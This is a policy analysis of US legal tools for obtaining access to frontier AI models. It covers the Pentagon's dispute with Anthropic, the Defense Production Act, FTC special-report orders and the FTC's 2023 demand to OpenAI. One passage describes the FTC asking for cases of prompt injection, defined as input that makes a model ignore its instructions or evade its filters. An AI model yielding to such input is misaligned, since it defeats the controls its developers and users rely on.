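Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Defense Department under a contract that prohibited certain uses. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to loosen its rules, but it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement.

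Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until Friday, 27 February, to accept the new terms. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, he threatened either to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stop using its products, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt its model to military needs. A defense official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". Claude was then the only model used for the military's most sensitive work.

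It was unclear whether the Pentagon wanted to change the contract or Claude itself. Rozenshtein thought the contract was the more likely target. The government could then say that it was asking for the same model with the same weights, and could rely on its power to allocate services on conditions of its choosing. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had studied how the Act applies to AI, said that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation wording arguably favoured the government. But a senior defense official told Axios that, under the plan, Anthropic would have to adapt the model itself and remove all safeguards, which would have raised the problems of a retrained model.

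Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the Pentagon carried out the other threat. Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the later court opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The government had never before given an American company this label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

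Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in a federal court in California and the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 in the federal appeals court in Washington. The two cases have had opposite results so far.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 27 August she ruled the designation unlawful. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Thayer (2026), responding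 on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

The appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the second designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, *Federal court says US government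 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Neither court had to decide what Title I allows, because the Pentagon never issued an order under it. In the California case, Lin treated the threat as one of several signs that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. An order under the Act would have implied that the company was essential to national defense. Rozenshtein had pointed out the same contradiction the day after the meeting.

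The dispute is an imperfect guide to compulsory testing, because Anthropic was already giving the Pentagon access to Claude and they disagreed about how the Pentagon could use it. In some respects, though, the government's case for using Title I was stronger than it would have been in 2023, since it wanted an existing product, for military purposes, from an existing supplier. It still chose to stop buying from Anthropic. Officials may have doubted that they would win in court or decided that they could replace Claude, since xAI had recently signed a contract for classified work and the Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI and Google. The threat also had some value in itself. Baker has observed that the mere availability of a power can be enough to get results through consultation, although it did not persuade Anthropic here.

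### From compulsory vetting to a voluntary window

Two months later, the White House was weighing a review system that would give the government "first access" to models like Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The proposed access was much closer to what officials had lacked in 2023. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) asked whether the President could make this access compulsory, and concluded that requiring a developer to disclose a model to the government does not fit neatly under any of the Defense Production Act's powers.

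They argued that the President would struggle to justify vetting a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort or to the state of the industrial base. They described Title I as a power over contracts, and the information power as a means of inspecting books, records and property to find weak points in supply chains. They thought using it to govern AI models would give a minor part of the Act a much larger role than Congress intended.

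This sounds more pessimistic than Rozenshtein, but the two articles deal with different demands. Rozenshtein was writing about a customer that wanted to use a model, the situation Title I was written for, while Ball and Frazier were writing about an inspector who wanted to examine every powerful new model. Ball and Frazier are probably right that the Act does not support such a general system, but they spend only a sentence on Title I and do not consider whether an agency could order a few weeks of testing on one model as a service. The government would have a respectable argument for such an order if the model had an obvious bearing on terrorism or the security of military networks, although no court has ruled on the question.

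Ball and Frazier instead proposed that developers voluntarily give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, access to their models two or three weeks before release. The leading developers already let CAISI examine their models. Ball and Frazier suggested that companies might agree because none would want to explain why it had avoided a federal test if criminals then used its model in a cyberattack.

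The administration chose a similar approach in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, national security agencies use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property. The government can extend this access to "trusted partners" it selects, so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure. The order does not require a license or a safety test, and developers still decide when to release their models.

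Officials finished a more detailed framework under the order in August but had not published it by 13 October. CBS News reported on the delay on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments, a question relevant to Britain.

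The administration is right to call the scheme voluntary under the order's terms, since a company that declines to take part breaks no law and can still release its model. Conner's description could still be accurate if companies expect to suffer for declining. WilmerHale advised its clients that the scheme's provisions might be added to procurement standards and contracts, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that the administration was prepared to cut off a supplier that disagreed with it about terms. But that dispute concerned military use and does not show that a company would be punished for refusing a pre-release test. Outsiders cannot tell how much choice developers have while the framework remains secret.

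### Why other US powers came second

The Institute for Law & AI considers four powers besides the Defense Production Act particularly promising for helping the government track and license AI: emergency economic powers, export controls, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The FTC works mainly by demanding information from companies. The national-security and contracting powers are less useful than Title I to an official who only wants to test a model.

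**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President control transactions and property after he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. It covers dealings with a foreign element, such as a foreign customer renting American computers, so it gives the government little authority over a US company testing its own model in California. Ball and Frazier dismiss the statute as a basis for vetting US developers because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading. The risk of losing in court became clearer in 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the core of the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the same law.

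Under US export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national in the United States. In 2023 its control list covered advanced chips and a narrow type of software for analysing drone imagery, but had no general entry for frontier models. BIS could have added one and then asked license applicants for test results. A developer that did not export its weights would not have needed to apply. The controls also generally exempt anything a company publishes for anyone to use. They can restrict who receives a model, but they do not oblige a company to show it to US officials.

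**Conditions on federal contracts.** An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer lets officials test it first. The agency needs no emergency or new statute to do this, and it can ask for any access it wants, including to a version without safety training. But the developer can turn the contract down. In 2023 the leading companies sold mostly to businesses and the public, so losing federal sales would have been a modest threat. By 2026 the military had become a much more important customer, but Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms.

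**Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934** lets the President, in a war or a proclaimed national emergency, close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. To reach an AI model, government lawyers would have to argue that a data centre is such a device. The institute places the section among its less promising options, and Ball and Frazier dismiss it along with the emergency economic powers. Even if the argument succeeded, the President would gain control of equipment, which is a drastic step if the government needs only a few weeks of testing.

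### The Act in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows that a stopgap spending law moved the expiry date from 30 September without changing the President's powers. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it took effect when the President signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

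The administration has continued to use other parts of the Act heavily. In October it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, drawn from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Those payments come under Title III, which covers subsidies and purchases, and do not compel anyone to act.

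The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April, would extend the DPA to September 2031 and limit the Title I priority power to public health emergencies and to national emergencies and natural disasters declared by the President. Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding the bill to the annual defense legislation. Under the bill, an official could use a rated order to test a model only after an emergency had been declared. This would add a step and make the order politically harder, but it would not be a firm barrier, since a president can declare a national emergency on his own authority. If Congress instead lets the DPA expire, the government will lose its Title I powers but keep the section 705 information power for another two years.

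## Studying the industry through FTC special-report orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could question AI developers even if its questions had no connection to national defense. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets it order a company to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer specific questions in writing, about its business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. The agency can use these 6(b) orders for studies with no law enforcement purpose, so it does not have to suspect the recipients of breaking the law (FTC, 2025).

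The FTC is not known to have sent a 6(b) order about frontier models before October 2023. In January 2024 it sent orders about investments in AI companies, a move VentureBeat described as one of the first significant competition actions on generative AI. It sent a second set, about chatbots, in September 2025. These two studies are the best evidence of what an earlier one could have produced.

### How the FTC runs a study

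The FTC often chooses what to study itself, though Congress or the administration sometimes asks for a study, according to the technology policy blog Project DISCO. The commissioners start a study by voting on a resolution, so an official in another department who wanted answers about frontier models would have had to persuade them. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, issued for the chatbot study on 10 September 2025, states the subject of the study and the reasons for it, and authorises "any and all compulsory process available", which includes subpoenas.

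Staff then send each company an order with numbered questions, which the FTC calls specifications. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), which it used for the chatbot study, gave each company 45 days to reply. Within the first 14 days, the company had to identify any information it did not hold and say who did. The FTC told companies to arrange a meeting with staff as soon as possible and encouraged them to propose narrower searches. If a company could not answer a question fully, it had to give the information it had and explain the gap. A company official had to swear to the finished report.

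A company that objects can ask the commissioners to limit or quash the order. If it doesn't comply, the FTC can send a notice of default and then sue, and a daily penalty starts after a 30-day grace period. Congress set that penalty at $100 in 1914, and inflation adjustments had raised it only to several hundred dollars by 2023. A developer could have ignored an order for a year and owed less than $300,000 in penalties, so the threat of a contempt ruling would have mattered more.

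A developer would also have struggled to persuade a court to quash an order. In *Morton Salt*, the source of the lenient test that US judges apply to agency demands, the Supreme Court sided with the FTC over an order for special reports. If a developer had objected that biological weapons were outside the FTC's remit, the agency could have replied that how a company tests a product before selling it is one of the "practices" that section 6(b) mentions. The FTC's position would have been stronger if it had asked about safety testing in general, with biology as one item.

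Section 6(f) of the Act lets the FTC publish what it learns when doing so is in the public interest, but bars it from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. In a letter sent with the January 2024 orders, the FTC's secretary promised companies ten days' notice before the agency disclosed anything they had marked confidential. She said the FTC would report such information only in aggregate or without names (Tabor, 2024).

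### Who can receive an order

The FTC usually keeps its studies below ten recipients because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which also requires the Office of Management and Budget to review BIS surveys. Under the Act, an agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more people or organisations within 12 months must first publish its plans, take two rounds of public comments and get the office's approval. The FTC went through this process for a study of companies that make money mainly by buying patents and enforcing them. It proposed the study in September 2013, received approval in August 2014 and published its findings in October 2016.

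The limit would have mattered little for frontier models in 2023, because only seven companies made the July commitments at the White House, and they included the leading US developers. But the FTC might have needed more than one order for some of them, such as separate orders for Alphabet and its British subsidiary, DeepMind. The FTC told recipients of the chatbot orders not to collect information from separately incorporated subsidiaries unless they already had it, which is probably why it sent an order to Instagram as well as to its owner, Meta.

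The Act excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers from this power. It also defines a corporation as a body that does business for its own or its members' profit, which leaves out most charities and universities. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, so the FTC can question it. OpenAI had a non-profit parent in 2023, but for-profit subsidiaries ran the business. The FTC listed the non-profit, OpenAI, Inc., when it announced the January 2024 orders, but its later announcements name a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

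The exclusion of non-profits would have affected a study of model testing. The Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of GPT-4, was a non-profit, so the FTC would probably have had to rely on OpenAI's copies of the center's findings. Gryphon Scientific, which did biosecurity work for developers, was a company and could have received an order.

### The AI partnerships study

In late 2023 the press reported that three cloud computing companies had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the two developers had promised to spend billions on the investors' cloud services. The commissioners voted 3–0 to study these deals. They sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, with 45 days to reply. The FTC asked for:

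- the agreements and the strategic reasons for them;
- their practical effects, including on decisions about new products and on rights of oversight;
- analysis of their effect on competition, such as market shares and possible sales growth;
- information about competition for the resources needed to build generative AI;
- anything the companies had given other governments in related inquiries.

The last item could have helped the FTC learn what foreign regulators had already obtained. None of the five items dealt with whether a model was dangerous.

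*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC's staff report, nevertheless describes the access that cloud providers gained by investing in AI developers. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service until the model was available on the investor's cloud. More than one partnership gave the investor access to core technology, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. At least one investor could obtain the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. Engineers from one company sometimes worked inside the other. These contracts gave investors closer access to unreleased technology than any official could clearly compel.

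Readers cannot tell which companies most of these findings concern, because FTC staff blacked out names and passages from internal documents and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain feature. The staff knew the names, so an official inside the agency would have learned much more than the public did.

According to the FTC, all five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from its fifth section. In that section, staff discussed whether the partnerships might restrict other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud providers, or give the investors sensitive information that their rivals lacked. Ferguson argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that such a quick and narrow study could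 not support broad conclusions about the industry's future. He told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns but valued the report for describing a few important partnerships in more detail than before. Staff had written that analysing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. The commissioners therefore disagreed about whether to publish speculation. Neither dissenter disputed what staff had found in the companies' documents.

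### The companion chatbot orders

The FTC's second AI study came much closer to model testing. After another 3–0 vote, the FTC announced on 11 September 2025 that it was sending orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they dealt with the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, said she had encouraged the study because of reports of alarming conversations between chatbots and young users. She also mentioned reports that employees might have warned their companies about releasing the products without enough protection.

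The FTC defined a companion product broadly enough to include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The definition covers any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering educational or professional advice. The FTC asked each company to describe, with supporting documents, how it had trained and red-teamed its models and what standards a product had to meet before release. It also asked which safeguards the company had considered, why it had rejected any of them, and what job title was held by whoever approved the release. It asked similar questions about monitoring after release. Some questions covered products that a company was still developing or planned to deploy.

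The companies had to report their assessments of any "negative impact", which the FTC defined as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a product's output, use or design. Read literally, this definition extends well beyond children's safety and would include OpenAI's tests of whether ChatGPT could help someone make a biological weapon. Staff probably did not press for those tests in a study of children, and a company could have asked to leave them out. But the FTC could use almost the same wording in a study of dangerous capabilities.

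The orders also show how much an agency can ask for under a power to demand written reports. The FTC asked for monthly figures on users and revenue, broken down by age group, which some companies would have had to compile specially. It also asked for representative samples of what the chatbots had told users on certain subjects, such as their own accuracy and risks. It did not ask for an account that would let its staff test an unreleased model, or require companies to test for dangers they had never looked for.

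The results are still mostly unknown, and no published report had come to light by early December 2026. The FTC was only beginning to receive responses on 10 November 2025, according to *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy* (Hughes, 2025). In June 2026 the regulatory news service MLex (2026) described the study as "forthcoming". Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, told MLex he hoped it would be useful to Congress and state legislators, and said it would also guide the agency's enforcement.

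Commissioner Mark Meador said in a statement on the study that targeted law enforcement inquiries could follow if the facts warranted them. In October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, rather than special-report orders, to get records of safety incidents at the companies, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. These demands are subpoena-like orders for investigating possible lawbreaking.

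### From the vote to published findings

The AI partnerships study was fast by the FTC's standards. The orders were dated 24 January 2024, so the 45-day response period would have ended around 9 March if the companies received them at once, but the companies kept supplying information until September. The FTC published the report on 17 January 2025, just under a year after sending the orders. Staff had limited the study to five narrow specifications so that they could finish while the findings were still useful.

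A study of social media and video companies took almost four times as long. The FTC sent orders to nine companies in December 2020, asking how they collected and used personal data and how their practices affected children. It published its findings in September 2024. An earlier study of acquisitions by five large technology companies took 19 months. It found 616 deals that the companies had not had to report to the government in advance.

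| Study | Recipients | Began | Findings published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology acquisitions | 5 | 11 February 2020 | 15 September 2021 | 19 months |
| Social media and video | 9 | 14 December 2020 | 19 September 2024 | 45 months |
| AI partnerships | 5 | 24 January 2024 | 17 January 2025 | Just under 12 months |
| Companion chatbots | 7 | 10 September 2025 | None known by early December 2026 | Almost 15 months so far |

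AI developers release models much faster than the FTC completes these studies. Google announced Gemini 1.5 three weeks after the FTC sent the partnership orders. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, while the FTC was still collecting information. Models changed even more during the social media study. GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading model when that study began, and OpenAI had released both GPT-4 and GPT-4o by the time it ended. By the time the FTC published a study of dangerous capabilities, developers would usually have replaced the models it described.

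### A 6(b) order before GPT-4's release

FTC staff see the answers long before the public does, so an order could still have been useful to officials in early 2023. If the FTC had served one on OpenAI on 3 January, with questions like those it later asked about chatbots, the formal deadline would have been 17 February, 25 days before the release of GPT-4. As in a BIS survey, OpenAI would have had to disclose the model and its test results. FTC staff could have compared its answers with those of Anthropic and Google, including whether each company had tested whether its models could help users with pathogens.

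If replies had come as slowly as in the chatbot study, where the first were arriving two months after the vote, staff would have started reading them in early March, little more than a week before the release. At the pace of the partnerships study, OpenAI would have kept supplying documents until about September, and the FTC would have published its findings at the end of December. An order sent in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training the model, would have left several months to study the answers, but the FTC would have needed to know by then that it should send one.

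The FTC could have reduced that problem by requiring regular reports. Section 6(b) expressly mentions annual reports, and the FTC's studies of the tobacco industry have continued for decades. This gave it a firmer precedent for continuing reports than BIS had under the Defense Production Act. A developer could still have trained and released a model between two annual reports, so the FTC would also have had to ask about models in training and planned releases.

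The FTC would also have needed help to judge the answers. It employs lawyers, economists and technologists, but the specialists best able to assess a test for biological weapons worked elsewhere in the government. Section 6(f) lets the FTC share confidential information with federal law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI. It does not mention scientific bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which later housed the US government's AI testers, so the FTC might have had to ask OpenAI for permission before showing such bodies the company's results.

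## Investigating one developer: the FTC's July 2023 demand to OpenAI

In the week of 10 July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records about how it dealt with the risks of its models, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). The Washington Post published a partly redacted copy on 13 July. The document was a civil investigative demand (CID), which, unlike a 6(b) order, must concern a possible violation of the law. This limited what the FTC could ask OpenAI.

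### How a civil investigative demand works

Congress gave the FTC the power to issue civil investigative demands (CIDs) in 1980, under section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 57b–1). The FTC can send a CID when it has "reason to believe" that a person may have documents, objects or information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. The recipient can be any legal entity, including one that is not a suspect. The FTC could therefore have sent a CID to the Alignment Research Center, which, as a non-profit, was probably outside the scope of 6(b) orders.

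The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023) contains the procedure that applied that year:

1. The FTC opens an investigation on its own initiative, or at the request of the President, Congress, another agency or a member of the public.
2. The commissioners pass a resolution that authorises compulsory process. One commissioner then signs the demand, a task that the commissioners cannot delegate to staff.
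3. The FTC serves the demand, which must describe the suspected conduct and name the law it may breach. The FTC can require documents, objects, written answers, testimony or any combination of these.
4. The company meets FTC staff within 14 days and brings people who know its records. Senior staff can narrow the demand or allow more time.
5. If the company still objects, it can petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand. It has 20 days from service, or until the reply is due if that is sooner, unless staff extend the deadline.
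6. The commissioners rule on the petition within 40 days. In the meantime, the company does not have to answer the parts it has challenged.
7. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal district court to enforce the demand.

The company must answer under oath, and someone with knowledge of the facts must certify that it has supplied everything required. Section 20 sets no fine for ignoring a demand, so the FTC depends on the courts to enforce it. The FTC has said it will go to court within 30 days if a company misses the deadline set in a ruling on its petition against a demand.

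FTC investigations are normally confidential, but petitions to quash are public. A developer that files one reveals that it is under investigation and has to argue its case publicly, which gives it a reason to settle differences with staff instead. Those talks can last a long time. The news-rating company NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash the United States Federal Trade Commission’s Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) is dated 16 January 2026, almost eight months after the demand it challenged.

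Court cases take longer still. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists one proceeding to enforce a demand, against the dating company Match Group. The FTC asked the court to enforce the demand in May 2022, and the court granted part of its request in June 2025.

If the FTC had served a CID on OpenAI on 3 January 2023, the company would have had to meet FTC staff by 17 January and file any petition by 23 January. The commissioners would have had until 4 March to rule, ten days before the release of GPT-4, and would then have set a new date for the answers. OpenAI could therefore have delayed answering any part it challenged until about the time of the release, while staying within the rules. If it had then resisted in court for as long as Match Group did, it would have released several newer models before a judge ruled.

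### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

A practice can be unfair regardless of what the company has told anyone. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* summarises unfairness as harm that consumers cannot avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. The Act requires the injury to be substantial, but it also covers practices that are only likely to cause such injury, so the FTC can investigate a danger before anyone is hurt.

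An official worried about pathogens would often have found deception the easier ground to use. If a developer told customers it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, the FTC could demand the test results to check whether this was true. The agency therefore has more to investigate when a company talks about safety than when it stays silent, although leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

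The White House commitments of July 2023 added to such statements by including promises to test models before release. Alston & Bird, a law firm, noted that the FTC might treat a failure to keep those promises as an unfair or deceptive practice. A voluntary promise could have given the agency a legal reason to demand the test results. But the FTC would still have had to link the promise to consumers, and the promise came after the OpenAI demand.

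To use the unfairness test, the FTC would have had to argue that a developer's weak testing or safeguards were likely to injure people through attacks carried out by someone else. A court might have found the link between the developer's conduct and the injury too remote. Cyberattacks are closer to the FTC's usual work, because it has brought many cases over poor protection of personal data. ArentFox Schiff suggested that if a model made data breaches easy, the FTC might extend its "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company can be liable for giving others the tools to break the law.

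### What the FTC wanted to know

The FTC asked OpenAI 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*. It was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy and data security or to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". According to Alston & Bird, the FTC also wanted to decide whether to seek money from the company.

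CIO Dive reported that some of the questions went back to mid-2020, about when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. For each large language model since then, the FTC asked what data OpenAI had used in training, how it had obtained the data and how it had checked the sources. According to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice*, OpenAI had to list websites, outside suppliers and the tools it used to collect data automatically. The FTC also asked how the company removed personal information.

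The FTC also asked how OpenAI retrained and refined its models, who took part, and how it supervised the people who reviewed the models' answers. It specifically asked about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. OpenAI had published little about its training data and methods, so a full response would have told officials much more than the public knew.

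The FTC also asked how OpenAI assessed risk and safety before releasing a new product, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* and SiliconANGLE (2023) noted. Frankfurt Kurnit paid more attention to the requests about advertising. OpenAI had to supply its public claims about its products' capabilities and accuracy, its warnings about their limits, and any research into whether consumers understood them. The FTC could compare these claims and warnings with what the company knew from its own tests.

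Several questions dealt with false statements about real people. The FTC asked how OpenAI tested for them, how it handled complaints, and whether it treated public figures differently. A Georgia radio host had sued the company in June 2023 after ChatGPT allegedly accused him of embezzlement. The Regulatory Review noted that the FTC had rarely brought cases over damage to reputations.

The FTC's questions on data security covered a leak on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes the leak to a bug in an open-source library, which let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment-related information of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Logan (2023), in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, dates the incident correctly, but ArentFox Schiff and Alston & Bird both place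 it in March 2020, more than two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The FTC also asked for every known case of actual or attempted "prompt injection", an input written to make a model ignore its instructions or get around its filters. It asked how OpenAI controlled outside developers who reached its models through an interface or connected their own services to ChatGPT through plug-ins. Logan noted that the demand came less than a week after OpenAI said it would open the GPT-4 interface to all paying customers.

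In one of these questions, the FTC asked how OpenAI made sure that customers' changes to its models did not put personal information at greater risk. An official worried about pathogens would have had a different reason to ask about these changes, since fine-tuning can bring out a model's hidden abilities.

### How close the demand came to frontier safety

The FTC asked OpenAI about complaints that its models had caused any of the "safety challenges" described in the GPT-4 system card, the company's published account of the model's risks. Those challenges include disinformation, harmful content, effects on jobs, the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons, and cybersecurity risks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The FTC was therefore asking the developer of the most capable model of the time about weapons, among other risks, and could seek a court order to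 compel an answer.

That question was too narrow to ensure that the FTC would get OpenAI's weapons tests. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked about complaints of specific instances in which a model had caused harm. If nobody had complained that GPT-4 had helped with a weapon, OpenAI could truthfully have answered that it had received no such complaints. It would not have had to hand over the tests, even though it had summarised them in the same system card.

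The question about safety checks before release was more promising. To answer it, OpenAI would have had to describe its procedures, including its use of outside experts. FTC staff could then have requested the experts' reports. The staff would have had to explain how these related to consumer protection, but a court would probably have accepted a connection to OpenAI's public statements about safety.

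GPT-4 had been on the market for four months when the FTC sent the demand. The law firms described no request that OpenAI hand over weights, carry out new tests or let officials run an unreleased model. FTC staff could already use ChatGPT like anyone else, but the demand did not give them access to a version without safety training.

The FTC's rules might have supported a bolder request. The Code of Federal Regulations allows it to require a company to produce "electronic media or other tangible things, for inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". An FTC lawyer could have argued that a drive containing the weights is electronic media, and that testing it means running the model. This argument is more attractive than claiming that weights are business records, because the rule expressly mentions testing and a suspect product is an obvious thing to test.

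OpenAI could have raised several objections. The rule covers handing things over, so the FTC would have needed its own computers and engineers to run the model, or OpenAI's voluntary help. The FTC would also have had to show that the model was relevant to a possible violation. Showing this for GPT-4 would have been easier after its release, when OpenAI was advertising it to customers, than in January 2023, when most consumers had never heard of it. OpenAI could also have argued that the demand was far too burdensome, because the weights were its most valuable asset and could have been stolen from the FTC.

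The FTC's rules also let it order a company to open its files to FTC staff for examination and copying. The FTC cannot use these access orders in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices, where civil investigative demands (CIDs) are the only compulsory tool. It could have used one in a competition investigation, but access to a company's files is not the same as a working account on its unreleased model.

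A settlement might have achieved more than the demand. The FTC often ends investigations with a consent order, in which a company agrees to change its conduct. The Regulatory Review gave the example of Facebook, which in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new privacy requirements. The FTC's privacy orders commonly require regular assessments by an outside expert, so a settlement with a developer could in principle have required outside testing of new models. But the FTC would first have needed a credible case that the company had broken the law, and the company would have had to agree to the terms.

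### The complaint and the leak

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI in a 46-page complaint on 30 March 2023. The FTC confirmed that it had received the complaint but did not comment further. On 10 July the group sent a supplement that described investigations in other countries and criticised the FTC's silence. The FTC's demand became public three days later, and the group's director, Marc Rotenberg, welcomed it.

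The supplement probably did not prompt the investigation, because FTC staff would have needed more than a few days to draft 49 detailed questions and obtain a commissioner's signature. The March complaint may have played a part, but the FTC had other reasons to act. OpenAI had disclosed the data leak, and Italy had temporarily stopped the company from processing Italian users' data. FTC chair Lina Khan had also written in The New York Times in May that the agency should use existing law against harmful uses of AI.

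The Post published its story hours after Republicans criticised Khan at a House hearing for being too aggressive towards technology companies (Hamilton, 2023). It is not publicly known who leaked the demand. ArentFox Schiff called the leak extraordinary because outsiders rarely learn of an FTC consumer protection investigation before the agency closes it or brings a case.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the same day that the leak was disappointing and "does not help build trust", but that OpenAI was confident it followed the law and would work with the FTC. OpenAI is not known to have petitioned the commissioners to quash the demand.

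### Senator Cruz's objections

On 11 September, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Khan (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). He cited the demand by its file number, 232-3044, and argued that the FTC was trying to regulate AI without permission from Congress. He asked for answers by 25 September.

Cruz's broadest claim was that Congress had given the FTC no explicit authority over AI. Section 5 does not list AI or any other technology. It applies to business practices in general, apart from some exempt industries such as banking. Cruz accepted that the FTC could act against companies that engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. That authority would cover an AI developer that misled its customers or mishandled their data, so his objection did not undermine the demand as a whole.

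Cruz also argued that the FTC needed more than "fearmongering and fanciful speculation" to issue a demand. He correctly cited the "reason to believe" requirement, but asked whether the FTC already had evidence that OpenAI had violated section 5. The statute requires only that the FTC have reason to believe the recipient may have relevant information, and the FTC can use the answers to find out whether a violation took place. The data leak and the radio host's lawsuit gave it ample reason to question OpenAI about privacy and false statements.

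Another objection was that the FTC had traditionally looked at the harm a product caused in use, not at its design. Cruz compared the demand to regulating the design of mobile phones to stop unwanted sales calls. This overstates the difference, because the FTC has long examined how companies build and protect their systems in data security cases, and the unfairness test covers practices likely to cause harm. Still, the comparison has some force against questions about all of a model's training data, because many of those details might have no connection to any injury.

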